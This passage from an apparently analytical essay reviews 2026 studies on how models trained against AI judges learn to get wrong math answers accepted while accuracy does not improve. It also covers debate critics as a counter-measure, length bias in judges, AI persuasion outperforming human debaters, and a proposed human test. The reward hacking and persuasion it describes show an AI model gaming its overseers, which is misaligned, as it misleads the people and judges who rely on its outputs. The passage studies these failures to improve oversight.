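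| Size of judge, relative to the model | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 45% | 99% |
| **6 times** | 27% | 86% |
| **15 times** | 16% | 47% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but even the largest ended up accepting almost half of the wrong answers. The model didn't become detectably better at math with any of the judges. In one example, from the larger of the two trained models, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Wang did only two to four training runs for each pair of model and judge, and the smaller model showed no clear improvement even when the rewards were based on the correct answers.

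In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts while suppressing their reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. Stronger judges and instructions to recompute the answer did not solve the problem either.

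Zhou traces the fault to showing the judge a candidate answer, which leads it to rate how plausible the answer looks. When its judgment was not anchored to the candidate, the judge accepted no wrong answers during training. Deliberators could do something similar by using only the starting record to decide what they would recommend before reading the query. But they might then mark down a good idea because they hadn't thought of it themselves.

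Designers could also give the deliberators an opponent who argues against the proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems for a weaker judge that stayed fixed. Without a critic, both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers grew less accurate during training. When a second copy of the model argued that each solution was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. With the critic, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. The model trained with the critic also kept that accuracy as training continued, which matters when designers can't check the answers and don't know when to stop.

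Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, although Kenton and colleagues note that the limits also keep the critic from making complicated points. In this experiment, letting one participant say more made the verdicts worse. A deliberation that runs for simulated years would need some other way to keep the member who says the most from winning.

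A critic may also become less effective as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of four forms of oversight. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but all four forms succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

None of these training experiments used decoupling, and it wouldn't have prevented the errors, because the answers misled the judge by their content.

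### Persuasion and human deliberators

Machines can also persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, who had each prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash prizes, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

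The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so a word limit on queries would probably reduce persuasion but not eliminate it.

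These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which left little time to check claims. They show that an AI can change people's minds quickly, but they don't show whether a week of checking would reverse the change. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, which is mildly encouraging if deliberators study a question first. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured changes in opinion rather than errors, and some people may have been right to change their minds.

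### How far model judges can stand in for people

The model judges in most of these experiments stayed fixed during training, so a trick that worked once kept working. A sealed deliberation is similar in this respect, because simulated deliberators who always begin from the same record have no memory of earlier queries. A living supervisor might notice after the tenth glowing proposal that the assistant's plans keep disappointing her. Designers could give the deliberators a similar advantage by adding notes on earlier mistakes to the starting record, or by letting one deliberation judge many queries together.

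The comparison has other weaknesses. Even the most thorough judge that Liu and colleagues trained reasoned for only about 1,000 tokens, which a person could read in a few minutes. The judges and the models they supervised may also have learned from much of the same text and so share blind spots that a human wouldn't have. Most of the training experiments used math problems with known answers, whereas a deliberation about a company or a person's life involves values as well as facts. Some of these differences could make people better judges than the models, and others could make them worse. For example, people might resist a formatting trick that fools every model, yet give in to flattery or fatigue.

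A week-long deliberation also requires so much computation that an agent might receive only thousands of verdicts, which would give it fewer chances to find a weakness than the models in these experiments had. That protection disappears if designers train a fast substitute on the verdicts and let the agent learn from the substitute.

Researchers could test part of the question on real people. They could train a model against a quick judge, collect 60 of its persuasive but wrong proposals, and mix them with 60 sound ones. Separate groups of people would judge the proposals after ten minutes, a day or a week, without access to the model. If the week-long group accepted far fewer of the wrong proposals than the ten-minute group and no fewer of the sound ones, longer deliberation would have corrected errors that the model had learned to exploit. In a harder test, researchers would then train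 the model on the week-long group's verdicts and check whether it learned to exploit new errors. At a week per verdict, 20 groups working in parallel would need almost a year to produce even 1,000 verdicts.
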